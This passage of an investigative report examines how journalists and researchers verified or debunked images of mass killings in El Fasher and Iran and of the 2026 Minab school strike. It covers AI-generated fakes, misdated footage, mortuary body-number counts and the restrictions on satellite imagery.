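On 27 October an RSF adviser, Imran Abdullah, told the BBC that the group's fighters were not targeting civilians. Two days later the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, praised his men as "lions and heroes" but acknowledged that "some violations occurred" and promised investigations. On 30 October the RSF announced Abu Lulu's arrest, with a picture of him in handcuffs. The RSF did not comment on the BBC's reconstruction when asked, or answer the UN mission's questions.

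None of these statements called the footage fabricated. Doing so would have been awkward because RSF fighters had filmed the killings and pro-RSF accounts had shared and celebrated them. Supporters did use generative AI to glorify Abu Lulu, with one image showing him as an airline pilot and another as a copper statue.

The RSF responded with videos of fighters handing out aid and residents praising them, and did not dispute the earlier footage. Geolocation can confirm that such a scene took place in El Fasher or Gurnei, but it can't show whether the people in it were free to refuse.

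The film of Abu Lulu's imprisonment had the same weakness. It showed guards leading him into a cell, and BBC Verify located the prison on the outskirts of El Fasher, according to Rainbow Radio (2025). But confirming the location could not establish how long he stayed there. A Reuters investigation cited by Amnesty International found that he was back on the battlefield in Kordofan, the region east of Darfur, in March 2026.

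### Fakes and misreadings, and how people caught them

People wanted far more pictures from El Fasher than were available. EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content* describes how four pieces of misleading material spread.

One picture showed a mother and child, supposedly just before RSF fighters executed them. Ellen Debackere and Daan Nicolay of the Belgian broadcaster VRT noticed a small logo in it. The logo and a reverse image search both led to the Instagram accounts of a man who described himself as a "creative AI specialist". He had written in an Arabic caption that he made the pictures with AI, but people shared the picture without the caption, and only the logo remained in every copy. A video of the same scene also had visible errors, including the woman's arms merging.

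A video of an elderly woman sobbing into the camera was also AI-made. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE got a high score for it from an AI detector, but its source was more useful evidence. It came from a TikTok account full of similar clips about news events, and the man who ran it had posted a video on Facebook showing how he used ChatGPT to make his material.

Another video was real but wrongly captioned, so a detector for synthetic media would not have helped. It shows a mother with three children and armed men nearby, and large accounts shared it as a scene from the RSF's capture of the city. Some added, without evidence, that the men had killed her. Matt Ford of DW ran a reverse image search and found that someone had posted the video in mid-September, more than a month before the city fell. DW's Arabic speakers then listened to the dialogue. The men, who appeared to be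 army soldiers, were asking the woman where she was from and whether she had links to the RSF. She answered that she was Zaghawa, one of the main non-Arab peoples of Darfur, and that the RSF had arrested her husband.

The last mistake came from people imitating the Yale lab. After its findings made the news, social media users searched Sudan on Google Maps and found red stains and rows of dark shapes, which they took for blood and bodies. One TikTok video about this had nearly 10 million views within days. VRT's checkers found that the satellite images dated from March 2024, some 19 months before the massacre. They also found the same discolouration in older Google Earth images, including some from before the war. The shapes looked more like animals, and the place may have been a cattle slaughterhouse, though the checkers could not be sure.

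The users had checked size and colour, as the lab did, but not the date. This mistake is easy to make on Google Maps, which usually shows a single, often old image without making its date obvious. Anyone who wanted to discredit the lab could have pointed to the error, even though the lab's method would have caught it at once.

### What 2026 added

In February 2026 the UN human rights office reported documenting more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the offensive, based on interviews with over 140 victims and witnesses. At least 4,400 were in the city and over 1,600 on the exit routes, according to allAfrica. RSF sources had given Lighthouse a figure of at least 7,000 in the first days of November. The execution videos from the berm show 16 men being shot. A count based only on filmed killings would have missed nearly all of the massacre.

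The UN fact-finding mission interviewed 320 people from the area and authenticated 25 videos. Survivors said they had seen Abu Lulu execute people at the berms and move through the university buildings shooting people. No published video had shown him killing anyone at the university. The mission concluded in March that the only reasonable explanation for the RSF's conduct was an intent to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in whole or in part. It based this conclusion on what fighters said as well as what they did, so the ethnic slurs in the videos were important evidence that satellites could not have recorded.

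Neither the Sudanese government nor the RSF cooperated with the mission, so its investigators met survivors in Chad and South Sudan. The few outsiders who reached El Fasher afterwards described a "ghost town". The mission cites estimates that about 100,000 of the city's 260,000 people had fled. Many of the others are unaccounted for, and investigators cannot tell from empty streets how many died, how many are in detention and how many escaped unrecorded.

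Governments and prosecutors have also used the images. Britain cited Yale's satellite evidence when it imposed sanctions in December 2025. In January 2026 Nazhat Shameem Khan, deputy prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), told the UN Security Council that perpetrators had often filmed and celebrated their crimes, and she referred to video, audio and satellite evidence (UN News, 2026). In July, however, Khan credited interviews with key witnesses for what the United Nations reported as a "breakthrough" in linking crimes in Darfur to perpetrators. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' El Fasher interviews included insiders. Prosecutors usually need insiders to establish who gave the order, even when a video can identify the man who fired.

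Khan gave no date for charges or arrest warrants, according to Geeska's *ICC closes in on Sudan’s RSF commanders* (2026). AllAfrica's *Sudan Sentences Paramilitary Leader to Death Over War Crimes* (2026) reported that a Sudanese court sentenced Hemedti and 15 senior commanders to death in their absence that same month, but for crimes in West Darfur. The ICC's investigation of El Fasher was still open in late October 2026, a year after the city fell, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

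## Iran, January 2026: leaked mortuary photographs amid fake protest videos

The most important pictures from Iran came from a mortuary where families were searching for their dead, whereas in El Fasher the killers posted much of the evidence themselves. When the mortuary pictures emerged, fake protest videos were already reaching millions of people.

The protests began on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed, and spread to 203 cities, according to *The Crimson Winter*, a record compiled by the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA). Security forces did most of their killing on the nights of 8 January, when the internet shutdown began, and 9 January. Connectivity fell to about 1 percent, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Dispatch* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) spoke to 21 people in the following week, including witnesses, relatives and medical workers, and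 found that many of the dead and injured had gunshot wounds to the head or torso. The authorities eased the blackout in late January, but severe restrictions lasted until 26 May.

### Placing and dating the Kahrizak clips

Tehran Province's forensic centre is at Kahrizak, south of the capital. A video of bodies there began circulating on 10 January, and the next day the activist Vahid Online posted twelve more. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak* reports that when the European broadcasters' verification network asked him where his videos came from, he said the sender had received them from a friend, and it was unclear who had filmed them. The network therefore had to rely mainly on what the clips showed.

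The building's exterior matched satellite images and an architectural rendering of the centre. A separate analysis carried by MyJoyOnline matched the size and structure of a warehouse next to it. A green logo on one body bag resembled that of Behesht-e Zahra, Tehran's main cemetery.

The best clue to the date was a monitor on which families looked through photographs of the dead. Each photograph was dated 9 January, and text underneath numbered it out of 250. Vahid Online posted the clip on 11 January, so it must have been filmed in the about two days between those dates, which ruled out recycled footage from an earlier crackdown.

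The three clips that Vahid Online shared on 14 January had no such screen. Eurovision News Spotlight matched them to an earlier clip by the brickwork, a blue sheet under the bodies, a bare tree and a truck. The same man was working at the truck's doors in the same clothes, which suggests that both clips were filmed on the same day. That day is unconfirmed, because the earlier clip's date of 10 January also comes only from a caption.

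The state broadcaster, IRIB, aired its own report from the centre on 11 January, blaming "rioters" for the deaths. A photograph that leaked the next day matched the site in IRIB's footage. This is unusually good corroboration because IRIB had no link to the people leaking pictures and had strong reason not to help them.

### Testing 392 photographs

BBC Verify had already reported on two of the mortuary videos, counting about 186 bodies in one and 178 in the other. Someone then offered it 392 close-up photographs from inside the mortuary. Shayan Sardarizadeh described the checks to GIJN and CJR.

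More than 100 of the photographs included handwritten Persian dates corresponding to 9 January. Some bodies had tags reading "unidentified man" or "unidentified woman". The team could read a first name or surname on about 28, and compared these with the names of dead protesters circulating online and with evidence of funerals and burials. It had matched five by publication and matched more afterwards. The little visible background fitted a video from inside the mortuary that the team had already verified. The layout, tags and handwriting also resembled those in six or seven videos that have emerged from the centre.

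A forger could have passed some of these checks. Anyone can write a date on paper, and names of the dead were already public. It would have been much harder to invent hundreds of faces whose injuries, tags and surroundings all fitted one real building. Any video that surfaced only after the BBC had the photographs is a particularly good check, because nobody could have copied its details into them. To protect its source, the BBC will not say how it got the files, so outsiders have to take that part on trust.

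The BBC could distinguish 326 people in the 392 photographs. Some people appear in two or three, because whoever took the pictures photographed the worst injuries from several angles to help relatives recognise them. CJR's introduction to the interview mistakenly refers to "392 dead". The Independent reports that 18 of the 326 were women. The BBC had names for only a small fraction of them, although several accounts say it "identified" them all.

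### What the state broadcaster's numbers show

Iran International, an exile channel in London, reported 12,000 deaths nationwide. On 18 January IRIB aired a report called "An Autopsy of a Lie". IRIB also aired an interview with the head of Iran's forensic service, who suggested that Iran International might have taken the figure from serial numbers on body bags, which had passed 12,000. Iran International said its figure came from sources inside the government and the Revolutionary Guards.

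To make its case, IRIB had to explain that each body arriving at Kahrizak gets the next number and that the count restarts at one every year. ASL19's *Factnameh Confirms At Least 950 Bodies in Just Two Days* (2026) explains that the fact-checking site Factnameh saw that these numbers could be used to count the bodies. IRIB's own footage shows number 11,607 on a routine death on 7 January and number 12,166 on 9 January, a difference of 559. A social media video dated 9 January shows number 12,554, which raises the difference to 947.

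The numbers do seem to work as IRIB described. Iran's year begins in late March, so reaching 11,607 by 7 January means about 40 bodies a day, and IRIB gave 40 to 50 as the normal rate. At that rate, 80 to 100 bodies would arrive in two days, so 947 is roughly 850 more than usual. The state's own IRIB footage gives an excess of about 460 to 480, an estimate that does not depend on activists' videos being real. Both estimates could be a little high, because more bodies may have arrived later on 7 January.

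Another official, Health Ministry spokesman Hossein Kermanpour, told the newspaper Shargh that a separate set of leaked photographs, showing bodies lying outside a hospital, was genuine. He said the hospital had run out of space, and the bodies were later taken to Kahrizak, according to AVA Today.

### How many people died

The national toll is much less certain. By 14 January, Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026) put it at 3,428 or more. Nearly all of that count came from its Health Ministry sources, who said the deaths had been registered between 8 and 12 January. The government later gave a total of 3,117 and called 670 of the dead "terrorists", according to *2026 Iran massacres*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on Iran, put the number at 5,000 or more, possibly as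 high as 20,000. By early February some estimates exceeded 36,500, according to ISD's *Axis of amplification* (2026), a study of pro-government messaging.

The best place to start is HRANA's record, published in late February, which documents 7,007 deaths in about 1,350 pages: 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children, 76 civilians who were not protesting and 207 members of the military and government forces. HRANA calls this a minimum. Where possible, the record lists each name with an age, a place and the evidence used to check it. HRANA says it withheld names where publishing them would have put people in too much danger, although AVA Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026) reported that all 7,007 were public.

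HRANA had another 11,744 cases under review. It would be a mistake to add these to the 7,007 confirmed deaths. *Country bulletin Iran*, a British government document, cites 6,221 confirmed deaths and 17,091 cases under investigation as of 28 January, from a human rights news agency that is evidently HRANA. In under a month, the number of cases under review fell by 5,347, while confirmed deaths rose by only 786. Many of the other cases no longer under review may have been duplicates or reports that HRANA could not substantiate.

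The government published a list of 2,986 names, but HRANA could not verify most of them because the list gave too few identifying details. Iran International said fewer than 100 of the 6,634 people on its own list were also on the government's. This small overlap is more likely to mean that many of the names cannot be matched, or that the two lists cover different kinds of people, than that almost 200,000 people died. That total (2,986 × 6,634 ÷ 100) would follow from an overlap of 100 if the lists were independent samples of the same group of dead.

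Identifying the dead takes far longer than counting bodies. By mid-February the Kurdish rights group Hengaw had verified the identities of 330 people killed in all of Tehran Province, according to Hands Off Cain's *Hengaw Report on 330 victims* (2026). Kahrizak alone had taken in roughly 850 more bodies than usual in two days. That gap is a good reason to think the true toll is above 7,007. The estimates in the tens of thousands may be right, but outsiders can't check figures such as Iran International's because they come from unnamed officials.

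### What people could not film

Most of the killing left no usable pictures. A witness told Iran Human Rights that security forces had killed between 300 and 350 people in Baharestan, a town near Isfahan, according to the group's *Widespread Killing of Protesters in Isfahan*. That figure is one person's estimate, and it is about as many people as appear in all the BBC's photographs.

Footage that came out later was often hard to date precisely. The New Arab's *Bodies piled up at Iran hospital after protest crackdown* describes a video from Tehranpars Hospital in which BBC journalists counted at least 31 bodies. The article dates the footage only tentatively, to 8 and 9 January.

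People in Shiraz sent the human rights group WITNESS photographs that showed only the ground, with blood pooled on the pavement. They had pointed their phones straight down because security forces might have seen them if they had raised the phones any higher, according to *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026). Apps that encrypt footage can help when guards search phones at a checkpoint, but they cannot hide someone filming in the street.

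A picture like that has no skyline, shop sign or building to match. Investigators may be able to identify the paving, but many streets have the same kind. The picture's value depends almost entirely on how much they trust the sender, and an image generator could produce a similar one in seconds. A woman in Tehran told Alimardani that she had watched cleaning crews wash blood from the streets of her neighbourhood, but took no pictures because there were too many security forces around.

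### Invented protests from both camps

The disinformation monitor NewsGuard found seven AI-generated videos of the protests within a week of the shutdown, with about 3.5 million views between them. Chopra (2026) reported in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that both opponents and supporters of the government had made them. In one, women smash a vehicle belonging to the Basij, the paramilitary force that helped suppress the protests. In another, a protester renames a street after Donald Trump. Government supporters shared videos of invented pro-government rallies.

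Anyone who looked closely could still see the flaws. In the Basij video, glass appears from nowhere and a person sits unmoved inside the van, according to The National's *Fake AI videos of Iran protests fill void left by internet shutdown* (2026). Yet one post of the video had nearly 720,000 views.

NewsGuard's total covers only a small part of what people saw. DW examined an AI video of a huge night march lit by mobile phones, which had more than 60 million views on Instagram. The woman who posted it said openly that she had made it with AI because the protests had inspired her. She may not have meant to deceive anyone, but other people downloaded the video and reposted it without saying it was AI.

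One recycled clip of a man tearing down a flag, supposedly at a Revolutionary Guards headquarters, came from Nepal in September 2025. Another, supposedly of a demonstration in Iran, came from Greece that November. A woman did light a cigarette from a burning photograph of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but DW established that she was not in Iran.

AI-manipulated pictures also reached newsrooms through photo agencies. DW reported that an Iranian agency, SalamPix, supplied them to Abaca Press, which passed them on to several international agencies. German law generally allows media outlets to rely on agency material, so many editors had little reason to check. Many agencies have since blocked SalamPix or told their clients to remove its pictures.

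Footage of pro-government rallies was easier to verify because the government held them openly, under guard, and international agencies photographed them. The fact-checker Farhad Souzanchi told DW that the state had provided the placards and transport, which a photograph of the crowd would not show. Government footage also drew some suspicion: in February, X users accused the Fars news agency of duplicating part of a crowd in a rally video, which Fars denied, according to The New Region (2026). During the war that began later that month, people also called genuine pictures of dead Iranians fake.

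### How enhancement spoils a real picture

People who enhanced footage with AI in January often only wanted to make it easier to share. Sardarizadeh told GIJN that he understood the motive but thought people should stick to the originals, even at low resolution.

A sharpening tool cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. If a face 12 pixels wide and 12 high is enlarged eight times in each direction, it grows from 144 pixels to 9,216, and the software has supplied more than 98 percent of them. Older enlarging software mostly blends neighbouring pixels and leaves the face blurred. A generative model fills in what faces usually look like, so the result is sharp but may resemble somebody else. The same can happen to a badge, a number plate or a shop sign, which are the details investigators need most.

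The Tehran "tank man", a protester dressed in black, sat down in the middle of a main street in late December, facing police on motorbikes. The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025) notes the comparisons with the man who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. The video was shaky, and AI-enhanced versions circulated alongside it. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the protester, so a face invented by software could lead both investigators and police to the wrong person.

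Enhancement also leaves signs of AI in real footage, such as smooth skin and garbled lettering, and a viewer who notices them may conclude that the whole scene is invented. Verifiers can respond by finding the original and comparing it with the enhanced version, but this is difficult when the person who filmed it is offline or in prison. In this case the man who shot the original came forward. On 1 June 2026 he released a video saying that he would go to prison the next day, according to *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment*.

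### A fake picture of a real massacre

On 9 April 2026, Eyal Yakoby, an American pro-Israel activist, posted a picture of blood-soaked streets that supposedly showed the aftermath of the January killings. Sardarizadeh identified it as AI-generated within hours, and Yakoby deleted it. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* lists the faults: nonsensical shop signs, a broom that merges into a hose, and perspective lines that do not meet where they should. No credible outlet had published it.

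The fake video showed people cleaning blood from a street, which the woman in Tehran had seen but not dared to photograph. Although it resembled real events, it was worthless as evidence because nobody had filmed the scene. Full Fact handled this well by saying in the same article that the authorities had killed thousands of people. If it had only called the video fake, readers could easily have doubted the massacre too.

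Alimardani and Rigot argue that a fake like this works even after fact-checkers expose it, because it only needs to create "an interval of doubt". There was some sign of such doubt before this fake appeared. Two days earlier, Yakoby had reposted genuine footage of Iranian casualties, and one person replied that AI and manipulated headlines had "made me question everything". One reply cannot show how common that reaction was.

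### The state's account

Iran's supreme leader, Khamenei, publicly acknowledged that thousands of people had died, according to the BBC, and blamed the United States, Israel and "seditionists". ISD found that official English-language accounts said little about the protests until 8 January, and then used the word "riots" about six times as often as "protests". The intelligence ministry released footage that it said showed agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, arming protesters.

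The mortuary photographs can't refute this account, because they show wounds and not who fired. The evidence against it includes videos of protesters being shot, which BBC Verify authenticated, and testimony from witnesses in several cities who saw security forces open fire. HRANA's figures include 207 dead on the government side, so some of the violence was directed at that side, but those deaths are 3 percent of the total. The state has also relied on televised confessions, and HRANA documented 369 that it considers forced.

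Fakes also helped the government and its supporters dismiss real images. An AI-generated picture of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran mortuary spread widely before people exposed it as fake. Government supporters then used it to argue that a real photograph of a grieving young woman at Kahrizak was AI-generated too, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026). To answer this claim, France 24's team found the brown and beige wall from the photograph in two verified videos and matched a white building behind the woman to a satellite image. From these, the team worked out that she had been standing in front of a large building with a red roof.

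The judiciary did something similar in a formal statement after Iran International shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed political prisoners being moved to a military base as human shields. According to Alimardani, the judiciary correctly called the video a fabrication, then used it to dismiss reports about the treatment of prisoners in general.

On 21 April President Trump shared a collage of portraits of eight women and claimed that Iran was about to hang them. The portraits were real photographs retouched with AI. Euronews (2026) reported that Iran's judiciary called the post fake news and that its news agency said none of the women had been sentenced to death. Accounts linked to Iran spread the rumour that the post was AI-generated. Alimardani found that all eight were documented detainees or had disappeared since the protests. One, Bita Hemmati, had been sentenced to death,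 and another faced a charge that can carry the death penalty. Trump's claim about all eight and the judiciary's denial were therefore both wrong. The next day Iran's embassy in South Africa posted AI-generated images of eight women and thanked ChatGPT.

Ordinary mistakes serve the same purpose. In July social media users reported that a woman had died in unrest in Isfahan, and she turned up alive within hours. *Old playbook, new 'victim'* (2026), from the state's English-language broadcaster Press TV, presented this as proof of a coordinated foreign campaign. One false report doesn't prove that, but it does show why a list of names is better evidence than a round number. If someone on HRANA's list were alive, the state could put that person on television, but it can't disprove an estimate of 30,000 that way.

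At the UN General Assembly in September, President Masoud Pezeshkian again blamed terrorists and Mossad, and called the protests an attempted coup. *Massaker-Opfer in Iran* (La Marca, 2026) gives the official death toll as 3,038, slightly below the government's earlier figure, and notes that the UN believes far more people died. Relatives of the dead have since publicly contradicted the president, risking their lives.

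## The Minab school strike, 2026: verifying while satellite images are withheld

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was seven weeks after the January killings, and Iran still heavily restricted the internet. Iranian media reported at least 175 dead. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

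Investigators again worked from abroad. Amnesty International analysed 28 videos and 30 photographs but could not speak directly with witnesses. This time much of the footage came from Iranian state bodies and news agencies, which had a strong motive to want the United States blamed.

### Who struck the school

The school stood on the northern edge of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) compares satellite images from different years. In October 2013, one guarded wall enclosed the whole site. By 28 October 2016, new walls separated two buildings from the rest. Images taken on school days between 2023 and 2025 show fresh painting on the grounds and people outside the entrances.

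Satellite images also helped narrow down the time of the strike. Al Jazeera (2026) found the building still intact at 10:23 that morning, and Iranian sources said a missile had hit it by 10:45.

Planet Labs, a Californian company that photographs most of the Earth's land by satellite every day, took images after the strike that showed damage to seven buildings in the complex. NPR, in a report carried by GBH (2026), said the pattern of damage appeared to come from a precision strike. That made a stray Iranian missile, the explanation President Trump later favoured, less likely. An expert quoted in the BBC's *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows* thought it highly improbable that a single Iranian missile had landed there during a series of other strikes.

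It was impossible to tell from the damage whether the United States or Israel had carried out the strike. On 5 March, The New York Times judged that US forces were more likely to be responsible, based on official statements about where they were operating. Better evidence came three days later, when Bellingcat analysed a video from Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency that showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the compound. The United States was the only country in the fighting that had Tomahawks.

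*Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) describes how Bellingcat matched trees, walls and power poles in the video to satellite images, then checked the shadows and looked for signs of AI. According to Frankel (2026), the Associated Press independently located the video using a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles. Another reason to believe the video, given by NPR, is that AI videos of this war rarely contained details of an obscure real place. This is weaker evidence when the source is a government that can film the place itself. The satellite images of the damaged buildings are stronger evidence because Iran did not make them.

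The Tomahawk in that video did not hit the school. Smoke was already rising from the school's direction when the missile came down. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing*, published on 27 March, used shadows to place the clip between 13:30 and 14:30. Another video, released by Iran's Foreign Ministry, was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30. The two windows are easy to tell apart because the sun was due south of Minab at about 11:54 that day, so shadows point roughly 10 to 33 degrees west of north in the morning window and 37 to 53 degrees east of north in the afternoon window.

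The morning video, filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds. The fourth hits the area around the school, but Bellingcat could not tell whether it struck the school or another damaged building about 100 metres away, in nearly the same line of sight. Footage of the smouldering school, in which the shadows indicate about the same time, suggests that the school was hit in this first wave.

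Iranian media also showed missile fragments that they said came from the school. Bellingcat identified them as parts of a Tomahawk, and the New York Times matched a contract number on one fragment to a US contract for the missile. Nobody outside Iran could confirm where the fragments had been found, as OSMP's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* also notes, and someone could have carried them over from the base next door.

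The public evidence showed precise damage to the school and neighbouring buildings, and an American missile hitting the same compound a few hours later. It never included a clear picture of a Tomahawk striking the school, so the word most of the news organisations used, "likely", was about right.

The images were weaker evidence of why the school was hit. A precise hit suggests that the attackers aimed at the building, but not that they knew children were inside. An expert told the New York Times that the attackers had probably mistaken the school for a military target, while Al Jazeera judged that the targeting was probably deliberate.

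### Al-Ahli: real footage and no agreed culprit

After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, newsrooms had authentic footage but still disagreed about who was responsible. Palestinian officials blamed an Israeli air strike, and Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket. As CJR recounts, breaking-news teams at the New York Times and CNN first cited Gaza's health ministry. Visual investigators then examined the videos, and several published findings that were inaccurate or inconclusive. News outlets later issued corrections and editors' notes.

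The clips showed a hospital courtyard in flames and, later, burnt cars around a crater. An Israeli bomb and a Palestinian rocket would be about equally likely to result in such footage, so proving it genuine barely helps determine which one fell. Investigators needed evidence that fit only one explanation, such as an identifiable weapon. At Minab they had an identifiable weapon and damage at seven buildings, which one misfired rocket could not have caused.

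James Harkin of the Centre for Investigative Journalism told CJR that verification reveals whether an image is fake, but that half-truths are the bigger problem. Iran's releases from Minab are a good example. A second Foreign Ministry video showed three Tomahawks striking the southern part of the base, with the school out of frame. The video had been annotated and a few frames were out of order, but Bellingcat still verified the impacts. Bellingcat asked the ministry whether a longer version of the morning footage existed and got no reply.

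### The two governments and the Pentagon's review

Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel. On 7 March Trump said that Iran had done it, because its weapons "have no accuracy whatsoever". Two days later he suggested that other countries, including Iran, had Tomahawks. Britain, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands have them, according to Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, but none of those countries was fighting in this war. Nobody has produced evidence that Iran has any. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military was investigating, and added on 10 March, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen."

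By early April, numerous news organisations had reported that the US military's own preliminary investigation had reached the same conclusion as the journalists, that the United States was responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The Pentagon did not publish the investigation, and in July members of Congress demanded its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

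In September Bloomberg described the unreleased review, citing officials who had worked on it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, killing at least 123 children. The causes included outdated satellite images and intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since it was one of several causes. According to Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), the officials also said the United States knew within hours that it was responsible. If so, Trump blamed Iran a week after his own military knew the United States had carried out the strike.

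The wall that separated the school from the base had been visible in satellite images for more than nine years.

### How the pictures stopped

The timing of Planet's restrictions on satellite images was lucky for the Minab investigators. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to fourteen days and included all of Iran. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding images of the region taken since about 9 March, after the US government asked all satellite companies to do so "voluntarily". Planet promised exceptions for urgent needs and the public interest, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026).

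If the fourteen-day delay had applied from the start, the first pictures of the damaged school would have come out on 14 March, a week after Trump blamed Iran. Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzalez, told the journalism site Storybench, in an article GIJN republished, that delays mainly reduce how certain a team can be while events are still unfolding.

Vantor, the other big American supplier, also limited who could buy images. It said it makes these decisions itself and that its controls "are not mandated by any government", according to Space War.

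Planet said it was restricting its pictures because adversaries might use them to target allied forces and civilians. Todd Harrison, a former US Air Force captain at the American Enterprise Institute, made a fuller case in the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*. He said Iran has few surveillance satellites of its own, and Western commercial images would help it choose targets and see whether its strikes had worked.

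Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, accepted the concern about targeting but not the indefinite block. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR, and he suspected that the real motive was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Lair is mostly right about ships, aircraft and troops, which move, but a two-week-old picture of a radar station can still show whether it needs hitting again. However, CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American commercial images, and Iran soon published satellite pictures of US bases from its own sources. The case for an indefinite block is therefore weak, and the targeting concern doesn't justify withholding images of a bombed Iranian town from journalists.

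The US government could have ordered the block under a power known as shutter control. Since 1992, American satellite operators have needed a licence that lets the government make them withhold images for national security, but it has never formally used this power. A 2020 revision of the rules requires such limits to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. A request that companies accept voluntarily avoids that test, and it is hard for a company to refuse when the government is its main customer. Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, puts the defence and intelligence share of some operators' revenue at up to 59 percent.

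### Where access stands

Reports from the summer seem to disagree about whether the restrictions ended. On 4 July Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, reported that Planet had reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. The trade site SatNews treated this as the end of the restrictions. Yet on 9 July Рудич described them as continuing, and on 28 August so did Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026).

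The most likely explanation is that Planet opened its archive without resuming normal service for new pictures. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reports that the United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July. The renewed attacks also revived the official reason for withholding new pictures.

On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was still limiting images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon, where they help measure harm to civilians. Some images do become public. For example, Reuters distributed a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

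The rules may become stricter. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial satellite imaging industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could supply pictures of the same places.

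### What the substitutes can resolve

Most investigators turned first to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, because its images are free. Its Sentinel-2 satellites take colour images with pixels 10 metres across, compared with about 3 metres for Planet's daily images and half a metre or less for the sharpest commercial ones. Sentinel-2 images are detailed enough to show a flattened neighbourhood, a burnt hangar or an oil slick. The New York Times used Copernicus to show the extent of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon.

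Sentinel-2 imagery would not have been enough to verify the strike at Minab. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) includes a Planet image showing one building with a hole in its roof. A hole 3 metres wide would fill about 7 percent of a single Sentinel-2 pixel.

Sentinel-1 carries radar, which works at night and through cloud and smoke. Bellingcat used it for a free damage map of Iran and the Gulf, released on 7 April and described in MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* (2026). The map relies on a statistical test, run separately on every pixel, that asks whether the radar echo has changed by more than its usual variation:

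t = (average echo after − average echo before) ÷ √(variance before ÷ number of images before + variance after ÷ number of images after)

Suppose, in an invented example, that a pixel's echo normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 unit and shifts by 3 units after the strike. With 20 images from before the strike and four from after, t is about 5.5, and fewer than one undamaged pixel in 10,000 would score that high by chance. With only one image from after, t falls to about 2.9. Nearly one undamaged pixel in 100 would score that high, so a million-pixel map of a city would contain thousands of false alarms. The method is therefore weakest in the first days after a strike and improves over the following weeks as the satellite takes more images.

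A changed echo also doesn't show what caused the change, since demolition and building work alter echoes too, and researchers cannot tell a school from a barracks on the map. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, reports the same complaint about the restrictions in general: without sharp images, researchers struggle to establish what a destroyed building was or which weapon hit it.

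Companies outside the United States still sell sharp satellite images. Airbus in France charges a few hundred dollars for one, and resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia offer others. New Lines Magazine bought imagery from Airbus for an investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. But buyers have to know which location they want to see, whereas Planet's daily coverage let reporters find events nobody had told them about.

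Free satellite images from Europe's Copernicus programme have also become less dependable. In late October, Bellingcat found that since March, images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had appeared more than 24 hours late instead of within hours. This contradicts an industry speaker quoted in ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*, who said Copernicus had "kept operating with no restrictions". On 5 November the European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures" but did not confirm where they applied, according to Agence France-Presse's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

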